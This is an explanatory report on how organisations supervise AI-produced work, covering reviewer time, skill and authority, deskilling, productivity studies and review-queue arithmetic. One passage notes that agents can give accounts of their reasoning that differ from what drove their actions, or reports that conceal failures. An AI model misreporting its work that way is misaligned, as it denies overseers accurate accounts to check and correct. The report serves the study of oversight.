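# How organisations supervise AI systems and keep workers' skills when AI speeds up work

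## What does an organisation need in order to supervise AI work?

Many organisations now use AI systems to write software, draft reports and analyse data, while their people remain answerable for the results. Supervising AI, which much of the literature calls "human oversight", means directing and checking its work and being able to stop or correct it. This has become an organisational problem because AI tools let one person produce far more work, while the ways organisations check that work, assign responsibility for it and train people to do it change more slowly.

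In an ordinary case, a developer at a firm that sells billing software asks an AI agent, an AI system that carries out many steps on its own to reach a goal, to change how the program rounds foreign currency. The agent searches the code, edits four files, runs some tests and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that colleagues can examine before anyone merges it. GitHub, a site where many software teams keep their code, describes the usual stages in *About pull requests*: colleagues comment on the change line by line, automatic tests run, and someone merges the change once the required reviews and checks are complete. A colleague reads the four files and approves. If customers then receive wrong invoices, the developer's manager has to explain why. In a consultancy, the agent might draft a client report, which a second consultant would read and a partner would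 sign.

The colleague is responsible for review, the part of supervision in which someone examines a piece of AI work before it is used. Accountability, which falls to the manager, is the duty of a named person or body to explain a piece of work and bear the consequences if it is wrong. The law adds other duties for some uses of AI.

Each team decides who may act as the colleague. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a guide to the site's own AI assistant, a developer who asks Copilot for a change cannot give the approval that the change requires; another reviewer has to. This keeps the person who wants the change from being the only judge of it. Since September 2026, however, a team can let Copilot's own approval count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), though the setting is off by default. A manager who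 sees an approved pull request may therefore have to check whether any colleague has read it.

Supervision starts before the review stage. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes developers who set limits before an agent begins, such as a list of things it must never delete, work out a plan with it, and occasionally watch it run. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for measures that prevent a failure before or during a run, "oversight" for later detection and repair and the governance around them, and "supervision" for both together. The broader term is useful because it includes preventive limits as well as review. For example, a limit that stops an agent from touching live invoices protects customers even when the reviewer is tired.

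### Time, skill, information and authority

A reviewer's approval means something only if the reviewer has time to check the work, skill to judge it, information about what the AI did, and authority to refuse or reverse it. These four requirements condense longer lists. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, ask organisations to assign oversight only with "the time, training, authority, and domain expertise" it requires. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive their requirements from the purpose of the overseer's job. If the purpose is to reduce risk, some action must be able to avert the harm. The overseer must also know that the harm is coming and which action would avert it, be alert and free enough to take that action, and want to take it.

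Time is the easiest of these needs to measure. The reviewer of the billing change needs enough time to read four files properly. A team's review capacity is the amount of work it can check in a given time at the depth the work requires. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, treats enough reviewer time as a precondition of real review and describes oversight without it as nominal. Agents can also add to review time. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when an agent fixes one fault it may alter other places too, so they feel obliged to reread the whole change. A team that runs short of time can keep approving work at the old rate by reading less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can examine and approval becomes a reflex, possibly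 long before any failure reveals it.

Reviewers need time to check AI work, but they also need to know what a correct result looks like, such as how a figure should be rounded. Manheim and Homewood regard the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of oversight. Detecting failures depends on understanding what goes into a system, what comes out, and how the parts affect one another. Work is also harder to judge when someone else has produced it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues compared agent-written code to somebody else's handwriting, which is slower to read than one's own. Reviewers who cannot judge the substance rely on what is visible, such as a confident summary or passed tests, some of which the agent may have written. This leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Sterz and colleagues note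 that the bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when the machine is nearly always right.

Even an expert can miss an AI's mistake when the answer looks correct. Passi and Singh followed a computational biology team that tests agents on routine laboratory analysis. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the figures fell within the permitted margin, and anyone who checked only the output file would have passed the work. The team found the mistake when it went back over the steps.

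A small amount of well-chosen evidence is more useful to a reviewer than a longer record. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A reviewer cannot safely rely on an agent's own summary either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents can give accounts of their reasoning that do not match what drove their actions, or reports that conceal a failure. The biology team's lead researcher checked another analysis with a simple plot of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should swing alternately; if they do not, something has gone wrong. Even this check can miss errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, and an agent that overlooks the difference can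 attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

A reviewer who finds a rounding error also needs the authority to stop the change. If the release manager merges it over every objection, finding the error makes no difference. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button or actions that the workplace ignores by default. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this condition "fictional human oversight" and offers a practical test for it: whether the institution can really slow, challenge and stop the system. Authority to reverse the work helps only where the work can be undone, which is true of last week's code change but not of a sent invoice. People who remain accountable but lose authority become what Passi and Singh call "moral crumple zones",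 better placed to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it.

These conditions can partly substitute for one another. An expert needs less time to review work, and a good plot can save a reviewer from reading a long log. How much of each is enough depends on the work. A developer may reasonably let an agent build a throwaway prototype unchecked but read every line of a payment system. However, none of the conditions can make up for the complete absence of another. If an expert has only forty seconds per change, or a reviewer has a full log but cannot read it, the approval is recorded without anyone having judged the work.

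Reviewers must also be willing to check AI work carefully, which depends largely on how the firm treats them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that requiring a human in the loop can create an illusion of control if the firm leaves pay and accountability unchanged. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of changes shipped has a reason not to check carefully. More accountability does not always help. Sterz and colleagues observe that people who must file a report each time they overrule a system may stop overruling it.

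### What the gains from AI can remove

The gains that make AI tools attractive can also remove checks that an organisation relied on, often without knowing it. Speed lets a person finish more work in the same hours, but colleagues may no longer have time to read one change before the next arrives. Personalisation means help fitted to a person's task and gaps in knowledge. It lets a developer who has never touched currency code rewrite it, when previously they would have had to take the task to someone who knew how. Coordination here means less need to wait for other people or ask them questions, which can remove the second look at the work that came with asking. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that some staff at the company, which makes the Claude models, described a shift towards asking the AI first.

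These checks were mostly unplanned side effects of work being slow and of people needing one another, so a firm can lose them without any manager deciding to drop them. This loss isn't inevitable, since a team can use the time it saves on writing code to read that code.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the paradox of supervision

A firm that notices a missing check can put it back, but it is harder to recover when nobody left is able to do the checking. The classic account of how that happens is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants (with some examples from aircraft cockpits) where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by in case of trouble.

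Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, including the rare and difficult task of noticing that something is wrong and taking over. By the time the operator has to take over, the skill for doing so has decayed. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After a long period of only watching, the expert may be a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. The operator also takes over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

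Bainbridge thought it close to hopeless to expect a person to monitor an automated system. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and an operator who has to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to confirm that the computer is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since at best the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. This leads to the paper's final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

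Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to office work. The operator of a fast-moving plant may have seconds to act, whereas the reviewer of a billing change usually has until the next day, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Manual skills also matter little in an office. The part that applies is about knowledge, which Bainbridge says develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". That phrase is slightly too strong, because although approval work may be tiring, skills fade mostly from lack of practice, and reviewers who still do some of the work themselves have a way to keep them.

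Checking AI work takes skills that people may lose, or never gain, by leaving the work to AI. Anthropic calls this the paradox of supervision, and it is the present form of Bainbridge's problem. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts. At some point the lawyer may lose the ability to notice a missing clause, the kind of fault that is hardest to see because there is nothing on the page to object to.

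That lawyer's problem is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A trainee who joins the same office today has a problem with skill formation, the process by which a newcomer first gains an ability. If the trainee never drafts a contract unaided, that process may not happen at all. A few months of drafting might restore the older lawyer's judgement, but the trainee may never have developed any. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about the automated plants of the day, which were monitored by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", skills that later generations would lack. A firm may therefore look well supervised for years because it still employs people who trained before the tools arrived, and discover the shortage of skilled supervisors only as they retire.

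Some engineers doubt that this is much of a loss. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, but higher-level languages automated this, and most programmers no longer need to know how it worked. On this view, the skill of supervision moves up to goals and designs, and people who worry about rusty coders are assuming that hand coding will one day return. The comparison holds to the extent that an agent resembles a compiler, the program that turns a high-level language into machine instructions by fixed rules. But an agent also decides how to go about the task. Passi and Singh call this delegating discretion, and somebody has to be able to tell when the agent has chosen badly, as it did with the single fly. Mitchell and colleagues give a similar answer to those who expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the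 user to weigh, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. How strong these replies are depends on how often agents choose a bad method, and on whether anything other than a practised person can notice when they do.

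## Which parts of work has AI sped up, and which have kept their old pace?

Most of the detailed evidence on pace comes from software development, and much of it from Anthropic, which sells the tools being studied. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of work with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August of that year.

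On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done as a result. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. Merged pull requests per engineer per day, a measure that does not rely on memory, rose by 67% when the engineering teams adopted Claude Code. For almost every kind of task, staff reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent longer than before, often because they had to clean up or understand Claude's code.

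Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it. They mentioned data dashboards, documentation and small repairs that nobody had got round to. This additional work gives reviewers more to check, whereas a planned change finished in half the time is still one change to read.

Between February and August, people stepped in less often in the transcripts. Claude's longest unbroken run of actions in a transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Developers may still be checking as much, since they can let the agent run and read everything at the end, and more than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

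All of this comes from a company studying enthusiastic users of its own product. About half of the respondents answered a post on internal message channels. The rest replied to direct messages, which 69% of recipients ignored, and the researchers interviewed the first 53 people who came forward. Respondents gave their names, so they may have been reluctant to tell their employer that its product had disappointed them. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, offered answers in bands of twenty percentage points. Someone who thought none of their assisted work was new had to tick "0-20%", so the 27% is a rough figure. The transcripts are better evidence of behaviour, but the sampling can only show that the mix of sessions changed, not how much the total amount of work grew.

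*When AI builds itself*, an essay published by the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, though the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

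The number of lines of code an agent writes can overstate its productivity and still be a fair measure of the reviewer's workload. If an agent writes forty lines where a careful engineer would write ten, the firm gains nothing from the extra thirty, but a conscientious reviewer still has to read them.

### Why felt speed and measured speed differ

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts. Perhaps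 prompting an AI takes less effort than writing code, and people notice effort more readily than the time a task takes.

The slowdown is now a historical finding, since it applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who knew their code extremely well. METR had trouble updating the figure. Its February update (METR, 2026) covers a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

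METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the trial required developers to do some of their work without AI and many no longer wanted to. Anyone who repeats the experiment will face the same problem. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, such as jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective. Tasks had also become harder to time, because a developer may work on one task while an agent runs on another.

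Workers also report that AI has increased their speed more than the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. METR attributes the gap to people taking on tasks because AI has made them quick to do. A researcher who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a day has worked about eight times as fast, but the dashboard may add little to the project. Anthropic's 27% figure for work that would otherwise not have been done probably includes many tasks of this kind.

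Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

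METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the latest measurement, partly avoids self-reports by examining how fast the company's models are improving. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

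One company has reported producing eight times as much code as before and, by its researchers' own estimate, four times as much output. An outside assessor has estimated that the company is progressing about twice as fast as it was. These figures cover different periods and use different baselines, so dividing one by another would be misleading. Still, the increase is smaller for measures closer to what the company is trying to achieve, as one would expect if some of the extra output is of little use and some is waiting for other people.

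Outside software, the evidence is thinner and relies more on what people say. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers believe AI saves them 11 hours a week, but that the effect on their organisations has yet to appear. Glean, which sells workplace AI software, published the index, although several academics co-wrote it.

### Work outside one's own field

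AI has also widened the range of work that people take on. Staff at Anthropic said that back-end engineers, who normally write the parts of a program that users never see, were building screens and menus, and that researchers were making their own visualisations. One back-end engineer surprised the company's designers with a complicated interface, and told them that Claude had made it. Similarly, in the transcripts, non-technical employees used Claude Code mostly for debugging, including network problems, and the security team used it largely to understand other people's code.

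The pattern holds well beyond one company. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier inferred each person's occupation from the transcript and rated whether the session succeeded. "Verified" success also required concrete evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of software engineers.

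Success depended more on knowledge of the task than on occupation. Sessions reached verified success 15% of the time when the person seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28% to 33% when they seemed to have intermediate knowledge or better. Expertise here means knowing the subject, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

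These results are encouraging about what people can produce, but they offer less evidence about whether people can check it. Claude rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and the researchers could not see whether anyone later used the code or found a fault in it. The accountant can tell whether the script applies the right rules, but may not know that it also lets everyone in the building read the ledger. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. When specialists did all the work in their own field, the person who made a change could usually judge it too. Firms can no longer safely assume this, so they may need specialists to review more changes even though staff need less help from specialists to write them.

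### Questions that no longer reach a colleague

Coordination has also changed for some people at Anthropic, though the evidence is mainly employees' impressions. One employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another said that they depended on their team 80% less, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, but conceded that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their teams worked together.

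AI can also speed up work without removing colleagues' feedback. One engineer said that building something, scheduling meetings about it and revising it used to take a couple of weeks. That cycle had become a working session of a couple of hours, with colleagues in the room giving feedback as the software changed.

Small requests between colleagues disappear more easily. An employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* said work used to run on a "gift economy of small favors", such as asking for help to get a script running. Each favour taught the two people a little about each other. Claude is faster and nobody owes it a favour afterwards, but the employee saw each request to it as a lost chance to collaborate. A colleague who helps with a script learns that it exists, and may mention that another team already has one or that the script should not touch customer data.

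### How much one engineer can now oversee

Two large rewrites in 2026 show how much one person can now do. Jarred Sumner first wrote Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig. Many of its crashes came from mistakes in managing memory, and the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects a large class of these mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines to Rust in eleven days in May. Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and employs Sumner, so this too is a company's account of its own product.

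Before translating the code from Zig to Rust, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should map to the other, which became a written guide. He then tried the process on three files before starting on the other 1,445. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and produced some 1,300 lines a minute. One copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for bugs, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change and were told to find fault with it. Early on, the agents kept disrupting one another's unfinished work in the shared files, so Sumner changed their instructions. For most of the eleven days, he monitored the process, read outputs and adjusted the instructions when something went wrong. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would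 have needed a year.

The final change added just over a million lines. Sumner would have had to read more than sixty lines a minute, day and night, to get through them all in eleven days. He relied instead on the other copies of Claude and on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now did not, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line inside a debugging check also performed a necessary step. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but Rust dropped it from the version that users receive, so a developer running the debugging version would not see the fault.

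*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent as 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about fourteen and a half weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and people reviewed the changes while new releases continued to go out. Toub's summary, quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), is that mainly one developer did in a few months what would have taken a team a year or two. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. Those headlines left out the colleagues who reviewed the work and kept releases going out. Their share was not trivial, since the pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each if they carried all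 of the new code.

Both projects are impressive by industry standards. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take two years or more, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one has to match. But a rewrite is unusually easy to supervise at this scale, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. In Bun's case, a huge set of tests could also compare the two. A new product has no earlier version to check against, and its tests may be as new as its code.

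But ordinary development can reach similar rates. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a Microsoft team whose nine engineers had 1,211 pull requests in one day. If all nine had spent eight hours only reviewing, with one reviewer per pull request, they would have had less than four minutes for each.

### What did not speed up by itself

Making one stage of a process faster helps only in proportion to the time that stage used to take. This is Amdahl's law, from computing. If a stage takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development time. At 30%, writing code eight times as fast makes the whole process only 1.36 times as fast, and even writing it instantly would make the process no more than 1.43 times as fast.

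Real teams can gain more or less than this formula predicts. AI also helps with debugging and understanding old code, so typing isn't the only part of the work it speeds up. But the formula assumes that the other stages have the same amount to do as before, and a team that merges eight times as much code has more to review.

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code, even though an automated reviewer now reads every change first. One of its engineers estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of their job. A good AI explanation can help a reviewer read a change faster, but forming an independent judgement of it still takes roughly as long as before.

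How quickly people approve work depends on how confident they are in it, as well as on how fast they can read it. Sumner merged the new Bun once every test had passed, but was not yet confident enough to release it. By early July, eight weeks after the merge, the team had completed eleven rounds of AI security review and was running an automatic search for faults around the clock.

It is less clear whether AI has sped up learning. Some of Anthropic's staff said they picked up new subjects much faster with Claude. Others said they missed what they used to learn while hunting for a bug, when they read code and documentation unrelated to the problem and learned how the system fitted together. AI can supply an answer in seconds, but there is little sign that people gain this kind of understanding as quickly. Reviewers draw on it to judge changes that look fine in isolation.

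Getting people to agree may be the slowest part of work. In the Claude Code sessions, people still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. When each person can carry out more plans, a company has more plans to choose between. Anthropic describes an "explosion" of ideas, tools and initiatives among its staff, far more than it can pursue. Two teams that can each build a working version in an afternoon still have to settle which one the company will keep and who will maintain it. One engineer expected to spend more time finding consensus and to leave more of the implementation to AI.

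None of this has yet stopped the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A company can keep up its pace by hiring reviewers, narrowing what they review, giving more of the checking to machines, or approving work that nobody has examined properly. A measure of overall pace doesn't show which of these is happening.

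## What happens when output outgrows the capacity to review it?

When an organisation produces more work than its people can check, simple arithmetic limits its options. Let V be the number of items that need review in a day, L the reviewer time each item needs at the depth the organisation requires, and C the reviewer time available. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the condition for real review as

V × L ≤ C

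If V × L is greater than C, the organisation can let items wait, let some through without review, or have reviewers spend less time on each. The paper presents the inequality as a hypothesis that nobody has yet fitted to data. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but L is hard to measure because nobody can say exactly how many minutes of review a change to a billing program needs. A team that now spends 20 minutes instead of 30 may be reviewing less carefully, or it may have learned to review faster.

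### A team that can review twenty changes a day

If five developers each set aside two hours a day for review, they have 600 minutes in total. If each change takes 30 minutes to review, they can review 20 a day. When 16 arrive in a day, the team has time to spare, but changes still wait because they arrive unevenly, and three may come in during the same half hour.

In the simplest queueing model, the whole team acts as one reviewer with a single queue, changes arrive at random, and review times vary widely around the average. If the team can review an average of 20 changes a day, the mean time from submission to finished review is 1/(20 − arrivals per day) working days.

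| Changes submitted per day | Review time needed, as a share of capacity | Mean time to finished review | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 day | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.25 day | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 0.5 day | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 day | 19 |
| 24 | 120% | keeps rising | grows by 4 a day |

Going from 16 changes a day to 19 adds 19% to the work but makes each change take four times as long. A team can therefore keep up with AI-assisted output for months and then slow down sharply after one more small increase.

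At 24 changes a day, the team falls behind by four a day. After 20 working days it has 80 changes in the queue, or four days of reviewing. Cutting each review to 25 minutes would let the team finish 24 a day and stop the queue's steady growth, but it would leave no slack for busy days, so long waits would continue. To bring the wait back to a quarter of a day, the team would have to clear 28 changes a day, which allows just over 21 minutes for each.

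Real teams differ from this model. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, the mean time at 19 arrivals would be about half a day instead of a full day. But reviewers specialise, so a database change may wait for one person while the others have nothing to do. Changes that reviewers send back also need a second review, which adds to V. Teams can put urgent changes first, and developers who see a long queue may stop adding to it. Teams can also spend more time on review. If AI saves each of the five team members an hour a day and they spend half of it on review, the team has 750 minutes and can handle 25 changes, just enough for the 24 that arrive.

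A loss of attention is harder to notice than waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that one change in ten has a serious fault, and that reviewers catch half of the faults when they spend 30 minutes on each change but only 40% when they spend 25. At 20 changes a day there are two faults, and the team catches one and misses one. At 24 changes a day, with the shorter reviews, it catches 0.96 and misses 1.44. The number caught barely changes, but the number missed rises by 44%. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the general point that an institution responds to the errors it observes, so it gets little warning as the others accumulate.

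### Why a firm may choose not to check

A firm that reaches the limit of its review capacity could hire reviewers or slow down. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper about the approach of artificial general intelligence, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) explain why the firm may prefer to release unchecked work.

In the model, each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is the cost of having an agent do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. In the simplest version, it equals i/K, where i is the task's rank from easy to hard and K is computing power. A firm hands the task to an agent once this cost drops below the human wage.

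The cost to verify is w × t/S, where w is the wage of the person who checks, S is that person's experience, and t is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right. This time can range from milliseconds for an error caught by a compiler to years for a bad venture investment. The firm pays for verification only if it costs less than B, the most the firm will spend on safety. This cost is broader than L in the inequality because it includes the period of liability as well as the time spent reading. In the model, someone who reads a contract in an hour but is liable for it for five years is therefore an expensive verifier.

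More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, but by itself makes none of them cheaper to verify. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do at an acceptable cost minus the share that people can afford to verify. If agents can do 70% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points. The researchers point out that this gap doesn't equal the amount of unchecked work, because some of the tasks people can verify may be ones that agents cannot do. If only 35% of all tasks can be both done by agents and verified affordably, people cannot afford to verify half of the work that agents can do.

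Leaving that work unchecked can still be profitable. Suppose a consultancy spends $200 to have a person write a market summary, $5 to have an agent write it and $120 to have an expert check it. One summary in fifty contains a serious error, which costs the firm $1,000 in refunds, an average of $20 per summary. A summary costs the firm $25 without the check and about $125 with it, so the firm skips the check. But if each error also costs the client $19,000, the average harm is $400 per summary, and a check that caught most errors would save the firm and client together well over $120. Using the agent and paying for the check would also be cheaper than having a person write the summary. Catalini and colleagues call the harm that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality. They expect firms to pay for expert verification where failures are expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance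 and defence, and to spend less on it where harm is spread thinly or appears late.

That incentive arises whenever a firm bears only part of the harm an error causes. The paper's larger conclusion, that human verification will become the main limit on the economy, depends on stronger assumptions. One is nearly a definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as a software test is, the model counts it as execution, so only the checks that need scarce human judgement still count as verification. The model does allow AI to check AI, but it adds a large penalty for shared blind spots, and the size of that penalty is an assumption. A reader who thinks automated checks can be made reasonably independent has little reason to accept the conclusion.

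The model also gives unverified work no productive value. That is too harsh for software, where a working bug fix is useful whether or not a colleague has read it. Greater expertise can make verification cheaper or more expensive, depending on pay. At a fixed wage, a more experienced person verifies more cheaply. The paper also considers wages that rise faster than experience. If pay rose with experience to the power of 1.5, a person with twice the experience would check in half the time at 2.8 times the wage, making the check 41% more expensive. The core model also takes the budget B as given, although customers, courts and insurers can push a firm to spend more. The paper sketches how competition leads firms to spend too little on verification, but leaves the full formal analysis for a later version.

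### Longer waits for review

If output has outgrown review capacity, changes should take longer to get through review. Most company data on this come from vendors with a commercial interest in the results. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams in 2025. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the use of AI assistants was associated with 98% more merged pull requests and 91% longer reviews.

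Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses about two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters with the fewest AI users to its two quarters with the most. In the quarters with the most AI users, the median wait for a first review was 157% longer, and the median time in review was 442% longer. These are elapsed times from work-tracking systems, so they can include hours when nobody is reading the change, such as overnight.

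In the imaginary team above, going from 16 changes a day to just over 19 would be enough to cause a fivefold increase. Faros reports that each developer merged 16% more pull requests and that the average pull request was 51% larger. If reading time grows in proportion to size, together these raise the review load by about 76%. On that rough estimate, a team would exceed its limit if its reviewers had already been using more than 57% of their available review time.

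The Faros figures need some caution. The company reported only measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use, which leaves out measures that stayed the same. Other things also changed at these firms over the two years. Some of the numbers seem inconsistent too. Incidents per pull request rose by 243%, but monthly incidents rose by only 58%. Both could be true of the same teams only if merges had fallen by more than half, but merges per developer went up. The measures probably come from different groups of companies, or are averages of very uneven ratios. The direction of the change in review times is more believable than its size.

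Merging has slowed down in public projects as well. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the pull-request histories of 2,860 GitHub repositories (stores of project code) that contained both agent-written and human-written changes. Between May 2025 and early 2026, the median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours for agents' changes, and from about five hours to about eight for people's. The slowdown for human-written changes is consistent with both kinds competing for the same reviewers. But part of the increase for agents' changes is welcome, because developers had begun to review changes that they used to merge almost at once.

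Waiting times also depend on the tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 by five coding agents and a matched group of human developers. Pull requests from Claude Code waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours. A long wait may mean that reviewers are overloaded, or that a project's maintainers live in another time zone and work on it in the evening.

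### More code written, but how much delivered?

A review queue should also hold back finished work. CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code each time a developer changes it. Developers usually work on a "feature branch", a separate copy of the code, and merge the result into the "main branch" that everyone shares. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) counts the automated runs on each type of branch. It covers 28.7 million runs from the first 28 days of September 2025 and excludes projects with only one contributor.

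For the median team, runs on feature branches rose by 15% in a year while runs on the main branch fell by 7%. Teams near the 90th percentile for activity had 49% more feature-branch runs, but their main-branch runs barely changed. Main-branch runs rose substantially only around the 95th percentile, by 26%, compared with 85% for feature-branch runs. CircleCI's headline figure, a 59% rise in average activity, is not typical of teams, since median activity rose by only 4%.

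The gap has since narrowed a little. In CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), the median team's feature-branch runs were up 7.7% from a year earlier and its main-branch runs were flat. The share of main-branch runs that succeeded had recovered from 70.8% to 76.7%, still below the mid-80% range of 2023 and 2024.

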